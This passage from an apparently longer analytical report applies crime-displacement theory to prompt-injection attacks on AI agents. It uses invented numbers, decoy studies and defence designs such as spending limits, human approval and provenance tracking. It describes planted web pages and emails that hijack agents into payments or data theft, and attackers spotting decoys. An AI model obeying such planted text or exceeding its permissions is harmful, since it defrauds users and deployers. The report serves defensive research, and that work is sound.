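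Attackers will switch to another agent only if it is both weak and suited to their purpose. Khodayari and colleagues found that the aim of planted text varied with the type of agent. Job applicants tried to influence hiring software, while attempts to run commands or extract secrets mostly suited customer-support agents. If an applicant's hidden note stops working on one employer's hiring software, hijacking a shopping agent won't get them the job. Attacks are therefore most likely to move between agents that do the same kind of work.

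### Do attackers keep putting in the same effort?

Attackers may respond to a better defence by working harder, working less or stopping. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a race in which an attacker searches for a weakness and a defender tries to find and fix it first. The attacker knows how fast the defender searches and chooses how much effort to put in.

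The table applies their equations to invented numbers. The attacker earns 100 a day while the attack works, each unit of effort costs 1, and the defender takes a day on average to stop a successful attack.

| Defender's search rate | Attacker's effort | Chance that the attacker wins | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

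When the defender's rate rises from 4 to 25, the attacker works harder because there is less time to find the weakness first. If the attacker's time is limited, a rival's agent might face fewer attacks for a while. As the rate rises further, the attacker works less, and stops at a rate of 100.

The model has only one target, but an alternative is easy to add. An attacker who could earn 10 elsewhere would leave once the defender's rate passed about 47, far below the 100 needed to stop an attacker with no alternative. If the 10 comes from hijacking a rival's agent, the attack has moved to another agent. But if hijacking the rival's agent earns 8 and phishing people earns 10, the attacker will go back to phishing, and the rival will be no worse off.

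Attackers who are blocked by a hardened agent seem quite likely to return to phishing while deceiving people still works so well. Proofpoint sees criminals using language models to run larger, faster and more varied campaigns, which probably makes phishing even more profitable. In a study that counted only attacks on agents, this shift would look like prevention, even though the attackers were now targeting people instead.

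Scammers who only added hidden text to an existing fraud have even less reason to look for another agent, because the fraud still works on people.

### Does the protection spread?

Some defenses protect only the company that uses them. If a company has a person approve every payment, its competitors' agents are no safer. But fixing a shared model can protect customers who have never encountered the attack. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI uses automated attackers to search for weaknesses in the agent in Atlas, its web browser. When they find a new type of attack that works, OpenAI trains updated models to resist it.

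A fix may also block attacks other than the one it was made for. Majumdar and Chavan consider attacks that fall into families, where fixing one member fixes the rest. Suppose there are 100 attacks in ten families of ten, and the defender finds one at random each day. Fixing them one by one would take about 519 days on average, because the defender would keep finding attacks it had already fixed. Fixing a whole family at a time would take about 29 days. This assumes that fixes always work and that later updates don't undo them, which may be optimistic for language models.

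Attackers can respond to hardening by changing methods instead of targets, as in the shift to social engineering that OpenAI described. This might be bad for weaker agents, because an attacker who develops a more convincing message to beat a hardened agent can also try it on other agents. Those agents could then face more effective attacks even if the number of attacks doesn't rise.

### Planted pages already reach the other agents

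The displacement argument depends on the attacker having to choose between targets, as a burglar chooses between two houses on the same evening. A broadcast attack doesn't involve this choice. If agents from two companies read the same planted page, both encounter the injection, and hardening one company's agents doesn't affect the other's. The second company's agents become worse off only if the attacker responds by changing the attack's pages, channels or aims.

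Hardening one agent could even help the other. In the model of target choice, the invented broadcast attack cost $200, reached 10,000 payment agents and earned $400. If 6,000 of those agents belong to product A and 4,000 to product B, and the attack works equally well on both, product A accounts for $240 of the income and product B for $160. If product A's vendor then stops the attack completely, a new page would earn only $160, which is $40 less than it costs.

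The attacker has already spent the $200 and has no reason to take down the old page, so Product B's agents will keep encountering it until it disappears. But planting another page no longer pays, so in time they should encounter fewer injections. Criminologists would call this a diffusion of benefits. It happens here because the attacker needed income from both products' users to cover the cost of the attack.

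The attacker could break even by rewriting the text so that it works on 0.25% of product B's agents instead of 0.2%, by finding a site where 5,000 of those agents will read it, or by demanding $50 instead of $40. A slightly larger improvement would make new pages profitable again, and product A's new defence would then leave product B's users worse off. Small changes in the attack can therefore determine whether hardening one product helps or harms the users of others.

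Targeted attacks are more like burglary. An attacker who researches one company and writes convincing emails to its agent has less time to attack others, and may well move on to another company if the first attempt fails.

### Shared models, rival products and unique targets

Improving a model that thousands of deployments share hardens them all at once, so attackers looking for an easier target have to find an agent that runs on a different model. Displacement should be smallest when the improved model has most of the market, much as West German car thieves had few easy cars left once every car had a steering lock. However, attackers can still look for weaknesses in the surrounding software. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found that poor separation between users' sessions, which a better model wouldn't fix, made it easy to extract other people's data.

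Displacement is most likely between rival products with unequal protection. If two shopping agents have similar users and payment powers, and one becomes much harder to hijack, a thief who prepares attacks for a single product should choose the other. The weaker product may be able to cope with the extra attacks without an enormous effort, though. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) calculates the chance that at least one attack gets through several layers of defence. If each layer fails 43% of the time, adding one layer offsets slightly more than a doubling of attacks. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but a message that fools an agent's model might also fool a similar model that checks its actions.

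An attacker who wants something only one company has, such as a particular chip designer's plans, won't switch to another company just because its agent is easier to hijack. If the chip designer hardens its agent, the attacker might try harder, attack a different agent at the same company, or phish an employee. To detect displacement, researchers would have to look inside the company, since attacks on other companies might not change.

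### What happens if attackers always choose the weakest?

*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) analyses an extreme version of the rivalry between products, a weakest-target game in which the attacker always hits only whoever has the least protection. The game is meant to represent attackers such as spammers, who want any machines they can get with little effort. All the potential targets choose at the same time how much to spend on protection.

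No fixed set of spending levels is stable. If ten companies have equal protection, any one of them can avoid attack by buying slightly more. If one company is far behind, the other nine can save money by cutting back until they are barely ahead of it, and it can then cheaply overtake them. In the only equilibrium, each company chooses its spending at random from a particular range.

Suppose an attack is certain and would cost the victim $100,000, and neither insurance nor full protection is available for less than that. The game's equations then imply that each company loses $100,000 on average, counting both protection and damage. Together the ten companies lose $1 million, although the attacker does only $100,000 of damage. They spend the other $900,000 on protection that affects which company is attacked but doesn't prevent the attack.

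Someone planning for the whole group would spend almost nothing on protecting nine companies and leave the tenth to be attacked, for a total loss of about $100,000. As a less unpleasant alternative, Grossklags and colleagues suggest setting up a decoy that has little to lose.

The waste arises because protection in this version never stops the attacker. In a second version, companies can buy full protection, which does stop the attacker. If it costs no more than insuring against the loss (for example, by keeping backups), every company buys it and the attacker gets nothing. Companies may still spend more than a planner would, because the planner would protect everyone only if the total cost were less than the cost of insuring a single victim.

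The game isn't evidence for displacement because it assumes most of the argument. It assumes that attackers can see everyone's protection, that all targets are worth the same, and that the number of attacks doesn't fall when attacks become less rewarding. It also describes planted pages poorly, because a planted page affects every agent weak enough to obey it, not just the weakest. The game is mainly useful for showing that if displacement were complete, companies could spend a great deal on security with little overall benefit.

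### Calculating how many attacks moved

Researchers can use the weighted displacement quotient for agents as well as for burglary. Suppose they count prompt injection attempts against three agents in the month before and the month after a new defence.

| Agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened agent | 100 | 40 |
| Similar agent without the defence | 50 | 70 |
| Unaffected control | 200 | 200 |

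Relative to the control, attacks on the hardened agent fall from 0.50 to 0.20, a change of −0.30, and attacks on the similar agent rise from 0.25 to 0.35, a change of +0.10. The quotient is 0.10 / −0.30, or −0.33, so a third of the gain was displaced. *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, also gives a formula for the total net effect, the number of crimes prevented after allowing for displacement. The hardened agent had 60 fewer attacks and the similar agent had 20 more, so the defence prevented 40.

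One month of counts like these would be weak evidence. Chance alone would produce a change of 20 or more on the similar agent about one time in 15. Wheeler's *Using weights in regression examples* demonstrates a related measure that has a margin of error and uses a second control for the similar agent. If that control stayed at 50, the estimate would again be 40 fewer attacks, but the margin would run from 94 fewer to 14 more. If the monthly averages were the same over a year before and a year after the hardening, the estimate would be 480 fewer attacks, with a margin from about 290 to 670 fewer. The real margins would be wider, because one campaign can send many attacks at once.

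The researchers also have to count attempts, because a defence that blocks 60 attacks lowers the number of successes by 60 even if every attacker keeps targeting the same agent. Successes still matter for measuring harm, so a good study would report both.

Choosing the similar agent and the control is harder than doing the arithmetic. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises looking for displacement only where there is a logical reason to expect it, so the similar agent should do the same kind of work and read the same kinds of text as the hardened one. The control should face the same general trends but be useless to displaced attackers, because the comparison would be distorted if they moved there.

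### How to test for displacement

A vendor's release of a new defence is probably the best opportunity to test whether attacks move. The vendor could give the defence to 20% of its customers in some industries and 80% in others, choosing the industries at random. Researchers would then compare the number of attacks on customers still waiting for the defence. If attackers move to unprotected agents, those customers should receive more attacks in the industries where 80% have the defence. If attackers give up on an industry once most of its agents resist, those customers should receive fewer attacks there.

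Vendors often release updates gradually already, so the test might delay protection by only a few weeks. A longer delay would be hard to justify for a serious flaw, but attackers may need more than a few weeks to adapt. The vendor could also announce the defence in some industries but not in others, which would show whether displacement depends on attackers knowing who has it.

Researchers could also set up decoy agents that differ in only one feature. For example, 50 invented companies could each have an email agent with fake data, and half the companies could say publicly that a person approves every payment. If attackers prefer easy targets, the other half should receive more malicious emails. The researchers would need to log every email, because counting only successful attacks would again fail to distinguish attacks that were blocked from attacks that were never attempted.

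Researchers could count successful attacks by giving each decoy a tool that no legitimate task requires. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that treats any use of such a tool as a confirmed injection. This rule is sensible, though an agent might occasionally use the tool by mistake.

No published study appears to have done this as of December 2026. The closest, *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), ran a decoy that imitated exposed AI servers and gave only prepared answers. In eight weeks, one server received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of the addresses sent a single request. Three addresses sent 601 requests containing a program designed to steal passwords and access keys. But the decoy didn't read emails or web pages as an agent would, so nobody could hijack it with planted text. It also recorded no multi-step sessions by AI agents and no use of its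 fake credentials. Hammouchi and Lenzini describe the trial as a check that the system works, not a measurement of attacks in general.

Skilled attackers may avoid decoys. A visitor could expose Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy by asking it a question that requires reasoning. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI attacker correctly identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when its instructions included clues about what to look for, and 19% of the time without them. If both groups of decoys are equally easy to spot, comparing them is still fair, but the result describes only the attackers who were fooled, and they may be the ones who choose their targets least carefully.

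Neither test would show whether attackers had moved to another vendor's agents or back to phishing. To detect that, companies would have to share monthly counts of attempts, using the same definition of an attempt and separating broadcast attacks from aimed ones. Including phishing and recording each attack's wording and payment address would also help. A payment address that disappears from one company's records and then appears in another's would be much better evidence of displacement than the two companies' totals alone.

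| View | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Every prevented attack moves elsewhere | Attacks on other agents and on people rise by clearly less than the number prevented |
| Attackers move mainly to similar, easier agents | Attacks rise just as much on agents that do different work |
| Hardening some agents protects their neighbours | Unprotected agents receive as many attacks, or more, where most of the industry has the defence |
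| Broadcast attacks don't move unless attackers change them | Unprotected agents encounter more injections while the planted pages, channels and aims stay the same |

As with burglary, researchers could miss even complete displacement if they counted too few attacks. If hardening one agent stopped 60 attacks a month against it, and all 60 moved to 20 rival agents that normally receive 50 each, the rivals' monthly total would rise only from 1,000 to 1,060, which could easily be chance. With a year of data before and after the hardening, the rise would be from 12,000 to 12,720, which researchers could probably detect.

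## Setting priorities for defence

Companies have to protect their agents now, before anyone has run those experiments. They can roughly compare measures using the expected-gain formula, because each measure changes a particular term.

### What each measure changes

| Aim | Measure | Term it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Increase effort | Training the model; separating outside text from commands | Success rate |
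| Reduce reward | Removing private data or outward channels; spending limits | Value per success |
| Reduce reward | Delayed payments; approval by a person | Share cashed out |
| Increase risk | Logging and account closure | Expected loss from being caught or blocked |
| Reduce provocations | A reliable way for sites to turn agents away | Value, for protesters |
| Remove excuses | Published rules against hidden text | Value, for casual rule-breakers |

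A language model can't fully separate commands from the text it reads, but software around the model can do some of the separating. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a design called CaMeL that turns the user's request into a small program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and enforces rules about how that data can be used. An attacker who plants a page could still supply false information but couldn't silently add a command.

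The brief discusses limiting what attackers gain from a successful injection by never giving one agent all three of private data, outside text and a way to send data out. For example, an email agent might read messages from anyone but reply only to approved recipients. The rule's main drawback is that it makes the agent less useful.

OpenAI suggests asking what controls would apply to a human employee in the same job. A shop expects some customers to deceive its support staff, so its software limits the refunds staff can give. The payment system should likewise enforce an agent's spending limit, so that an attacker can't get around it by deceiving the model.

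In the hypothetical broadcast attack, 20 agents paid $40 each, and the attacker cashed out $400 after spending $200. A $10 limit per payment would cut that income to $100. But a thief could ask for only $3, as in the fake licence page example, or charge the same agent repeatedly. The limit should apply to total spending over a day or week, and payments to new recipients should need approval.

The attacker's income is proportional to the success rate, the value per success and the share cashed out, so halving any two of them cuts it to a quarter. Account closure only subtracts an amount from what the attacker earns. An expected loss of $250 from closed accounts would make the $400 attack unprofitable, but it would matter little to an attacker who reached ten times as many agents and earned $4,000.

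The Frontier Model Forum warns that human approval may give only an illusion of oversight if users click through the requests. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, its user will see a malicious request about once every 200 days. Companies should probably require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

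Logs can also be misleading. The agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to contracts and payments. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. To be useful, the logs would also have to show what the agent had just read and which tools it had used.

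### Companies that control many settings

Suppose one company runs 100 of the 10,000 payment agents in the invented attack and makes them impossible to hijack. The attacker's income falls from $400 to $396, and planting the page is still profitable. If a search company instead demotes the page so that half as many agents read it, the income falls to $200 and the attacker only breaks even.

Criminologists would call the search company a place manager. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among developers, deployers, tool providers, users, and third parties such as merchants and host sites. The table applies the same idea to the companies involved in the attacks described earlier.

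| Who | What they can do | Term they change | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Retrain models and update filters | Success rate | Excessive permissions granted by a customer |
| Search and advertising companies | Remove planted pages and adverts | Agents reached | Email and private documents |
| Add-on marketplaces | Check listings and ban sellers | Agents reached, expected loss | Add-ons installed from elsewhere |
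| Code hosts | Remove repositories and close accounts | Agents reached, expected loss | Attacks from new accounts |
| Payment firms | Delay or reverse payments | Share cashed out | Stolen data |

Model providers can act quickly when they also run the product. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine that lets Google block a newly discovered attack by changing a setting, which is faster than retraining a model. Google also keeps a catalogue of attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports. It generates variations on each attack and uses them to retrain its defences. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no rates.

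Marketplaces can check an add-on before thousands of agents use it. Some developers already send users to directories of vetted tools, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The cyber agencies recommend a trusted registry, partly because attackers can publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones. They also warn that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and recommend a standard format for descriptions that leaves out promotional language.

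The search engine, GitHub and the payment firm each had a chance to interrupt the fake licence scam. The payment firm could have done so without knowing whether a page had tricked an agent or a person. *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime* (Cook and MacDonald, 2011) mentions that credit card companies already monitor activity and suspend cards that look fraudulent.

Shared controls have drawbacks. An honest business could lose most of its visitors if a search company blocked it by mistake, but would lose very little if one agent did. Search companies and marketplaces would also miss a malicious email aimed at a single company, so individual deployments still need their own protection.

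### Who benefits from protection?

The companies best placed to stop an attack may have little reason to pay for it. Clotfelter (1978), in *Private security and the public safety*, discussed a similar problem with ordinary crime: what is worthwhile for one potential victim may not be worthwhile for victims as a group. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, developed a more detailed model, in which each household tries to minimise its total cost:

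> Total cost = (chance of theft × amount stolen) + cost of precautions

Precautions can lower this total in three ways:

- **Theft reduction:** a safe limits what a burglar can take after getting in.
- **Diversion:** bars on the windows send the burglar to another house.
- **Deterrence:** if every household has a safe, burglary pays less and burglars do less of it.

A household deciding alone ignores deterrence, because one more safe hardly changes what burglars earn. A hidden safe doesn't divert burglars to other homes either, so Shavell concludes that households buy less hidden protection than they would if they decided together. When protection is visible, households still ignore deterrence but benefit from diverting burglars elsewhere, so they may buy too much or too little.

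Suppose 100 companies each expect to lose $1,000 a year to attacks on their agents. One company can pay $600 to have a person check every payment, and can announce this publicly. If the attackers move to the other companies, the company with the checks avoids $1,000 in losses, but the group is $600 worse off. A hidden defence also costs $600. It saves its owner $200 and saves the other 99 companies $10 each by making attacks less profitable. The total benefit is $1,190, but no company would spend $600 to save itself $200.

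Much of an agent's protection is hidden, since attackers can often identify the product but not its settings. Companies are therefore more likely to buy too little of it. In the extreme case of LoJack, a hidden tracking device for stolen cars, Ayres and Levitt estimated that buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

A company could make hidden protection visible by advertising it. Shavell gives the example of a window sticker for a car alarm. The sticker deters thieves only if they believe that owners without the alarm can't get one. A statement on a website is even easier to fake, and it might also suggest to attackers that the company has something worth protecting.

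Shavell's measure of social cost is more unusual because it excludes the value of stolen goods, on the grounds that the thief gains what the victim loses. It counts only the thief's effort and the victims' spending on precautions, so by this measure victims who act together will spend too much on protection. The measure fits a diverted payment better than a deleted database, because deleting a database makes nobody richer. People who think theft itself should count as a loss can use the victims' combined costs as the standard instead.

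Even visible protection can reduce crime overall, not just move it elsewhere. Cook and MacDonald argue that guarding the most lucrative targets lowers the rewards of crime, so fewer people commit it. If attackers can no longer hijack the agents that control large payments, some may not find the remaining agents worth attacking.

Shavell suggests subsidies where people buy too little protection and taxes where they buy too much. Cook and MacDonald studied another solution, business improvement districts in Los Angeles. Property owners set up an organisation that taxes every owner, including those who didn't sign the petition to create it, and spends some of the money on security. The benefits of that security spending were about 20 times its cost. A marketplace for agent add-ons could similarly charge every seller for security checks, although the Los Angeles results don't show that the return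 would be nearly as high.

### Two rankings of four deployments

Security teams often start with the agent that could do the most damage. Four invented deployments show how this differs from starting with the agent that offers attackers the most profit:

- A shopping assistant with 50,000 users reads web pages and can spend up to $40 per user without approval.
- A coding agent reads bug reports from strangers, and its credentials reach the system that publishes a popular program.
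- A law firm's agent reads outside email and can open confidential contracts.
- A power company's agent reads suppliers' email and can switch off equipment.

| | Shopping | Coding | Law firm | Power company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reached | 50,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Success rate | 0.2% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Value per success | $40 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Share cashed out | 50% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
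| Expected income | $2,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $100 |
| All costs, including risk | $300 | $2,500 | $3,000 | $7,000 |
| Expected gain | $1,700 | $2,500 | −$500 | −$6,900 |
| **Rank by opportunity** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Worst possible damage | $2 million | $20 million | $5 million | $100 million |
| **Rank by damage** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The coding agent ranks near the top by both damage and opportunity, so it is an easy choice for priority in defence. The power company's agent ranks first by damage but last by opportunity, because a thief can't sell a blackout and the company would almost certainly refuse to pay a ransom. An attack on the shopping assistant would do the least damage of the four, but a thief would choose it second.

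The ranking by opportunity can change even if the agents stay the same. If a service for sorting and selling stolen documents raised the share of a thief targeting the law firm from 10% to 20%, the expected gain would rise to $2,000 and the firm would rank above the shopping assistant. The firm's worst possible damage would still be $5 million.

The coding agent ranks this high only because its value includes what its credentials can reach.

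### A forecasting score for agents

Defenders of ordinary software can already rank flaws by likelihood of attack. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a known software flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security teams, runs EPSS and publishes free scores daily.

EPSS can save a lot of work. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) compared an earlier version with the common rule of fixing every flaw with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10. That rule covered 82% of the flaws attackers tried to exploit in the following month, but required fixing 58% of all published flaws. EPSS covered the same share but required fixing only 7.3%. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the version announced for June 2026 covers more than 318,000 flaws and scores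 0.633 on a measure of ranking accuracy, compared with 0.514 for the previous version. Random guessing would score about 0.025. Empirical Security helps build EPSS and sells support for it.

EPSS doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS also doesn't account for the defences at a particular site. A company therefore has to combine the score with its own knowledge of both, and would have to do the same with a score for agents.

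The 30-day window can also make a risk look small. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen et al., 2026) converts the monthly score into a yearly one by assuming that the monthly score stays constant. A 3% chance in 30 days then becomes about 31% over a year. The yearly figure is more relevant to a company deciding whether to deploy an agent at all.

An equivalent for agents would need several kinds of data:

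- **A standard unit to score.** A software flaw is the same wherever the software runs, but each deployment has its own data and permissions. It may be more practical to score common types, such as a particular browsing agent with payment access.
- **Dated records of attempts, including failures.** Jacobs and colleagues used 6.4 million records of attempted exploitation over six and a half years, from four organisations with large networks of sensors. Agent vendors, email services and decoys would have to supply similar records.
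- **Records of deployments that nobody attacked.** Without these, researchers can't tell whether a feature attracts attackers or is just common.
- **Features measured before the attacks.** These would include who can write the text an agent reads, what it can do without approval, how many people use it, how it performs in tests, and whether a working attack is public. Published exploit code was the most informative type of feature in the version of EPSS that Jacobs and colleagues described.
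- **Labels that separate crime from tests and pranks.** Jacobs and colleagues couldn't do this, but thought that few of their records came from researchers. Nobody could safely assume the same about prompt injection, since pranks are so common in web scans.

Researchers would then have to train the score on past attacks and test it on later ones. The cyber agencies say that threat intelligence about agents is still evolving, and that industry reports focus more on misuse of AI platforms than on threats unique to agents. A useful score will probably take some time to develop, but companies could start by recording injection attempts in a common format.

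### Rare attacks can cause most of the damage

An opportunity ranking can miss the attacks that matter most. In December 2015, attackers used phishing to get into the networks of Ukrainian power companies, then cut power to as many as 225,000 customers for about three hours. Hellsten and colleagues, who reconstructed one of the networks, explain that flaws in substation equipment get very low EPSS scores because criminals would struggle to make money from them. The attackers in Ukraine evidently wanted something other than money. A target with little appeal to thieves therefore isn't necessarily safe, although one blackout doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

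EPSS can also give low scores to flaws that attackers later exploit. Some of these cases are expected even if the scores are accurate. If 100 flaws each have a 10% chance of being exploited, attackers should exploit about ten of them. Hellsten and colleagues cite a finding from *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* that only 19.9% of exploited flaws had ever scored above 0.5. A company that acted only on scores above 0.5 would therefore miss most of the flaws it needed to fix. Jacobs and colleagues covered 82% of exploited flaws by using a much lower threshold of 0.088.

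The four invented deployments have the same problem. A successful campaign against the shopping assistant takes $4,000 from its users, so 12 a year would cost them $48,000. If the power company's agent faces one serious attack every ten years, with a 1% chance of causing $100 million in damage, its expected loss is $100,000 a year, more than twice as much. If the attack comes once a century, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, less than the shopping assistant's. Nobody has the data to tell which attack rate is closer to the truth.

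One way around this is a minimum standard for every deployment that could do serious damage, however unlikely an attack seems. Opportunity would then guide only the spending above that minimum. The cyber agencies' recommendations suggest what it might include:

- The agent has only the permissions its task requires.
- A person approves actions that are high-impact or difficult to reverse.
- The agent can't change its own permissions or its logs.
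- Operators can interrupt the agent and undo its changes where possible.

The agencies go further and say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If the power company followed this advice, its agent could draft a maintenance schedule for an engineer to carry out, but could not switch anything off itself. This restriction would remove most of the danger for very little money.

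Car security offers a precedent for compulsory standards. Field, a researcher at the UK Home Office, estimated that car theft cost the United States about $45 per car per year in 1985, enough to justify spending a few hundred dollars per car on built-in security. Owners had little reason to pay for it, because insurance premiums and government spending covered most of the cost of theft. He argued that governments should set a security standard for all cars. A similar standard for agents would be harder to write, because the same permission may be harmless in one deployment and dangerous in another, whereas a lock does the same job in every car.

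### Attackers can respond to the ranking

If defenders concentrate on high-scoring deployments, attackers may move to low-scoring ones. Jacobs and colleagues raised this possibility for EPSS but knew of no evidence that it had happened by 2023. This shift may be more likely with agents, because writing new text is usually easier than writing a new software exploit. Test results can also go out of date quickly, as the coding-agent tests showed.

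Frequent updates would help, but they can't include a new kind of attack until somebody has recorded it. Companies can rely less on forecasts by choosing measures that work whatever the attacker writes, such as removing an agent's access to the payroll. The minimum standard consists mostly of such measures.

Publishing scores could also help attackers. EPSS scores are public, but they rate flaws without revealing which companies have them. A public list of named deployments, with their protections and what an attacker could expect to gain, would help attackers choose targets. Vendors could publish scores for general types of agent and give customers their own results privately.

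### Displaced harm may fall on people with less money

Suppose a vendor hardens its paid shopping agent but not the free version. Thefts from paying customers fall by 100 a month, while thefts from free users rise by 40. Total thefts fall by 60, which would be a success in an ordinary evaluation, but free users are worse off, and many of them probably have less money than the paying customers.

Cook and MacDonald raise the same concern about private security that only moves crime elsewhere. They also cite a warning that wealthy people may become less willing to support public policing once they have bought their own protection. Large companies with well-defended agents might likewise be less willing to pay for shared defences.

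*"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime*, a law review article, takes the opposite view. It argues that the victims whom crime harms most tend to take the most precautions, so displacement may move crime toward people it harms less. For example, a hospital may protect its agent better than a cinema does, and society is better off if the attacker chooses the cinema. The argument is reasonable when precautions reflect how much people have to lose, but much weaker when they reflect how much people can afford, because losing $40 could hurt a free user far more than a paying one.

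Vendors could avoid much of this problem by including basic protection in every version and charging only for extras such as detailed reports. Payment firms could also apply the same delays to all new recipients, whichever agent sends the money. If vendors have to introduce protection in stages, they should compare attacks on free and paying users, and on small and large companies, because total attacks can fall while attacks on the customers least able to bear the losses rise.
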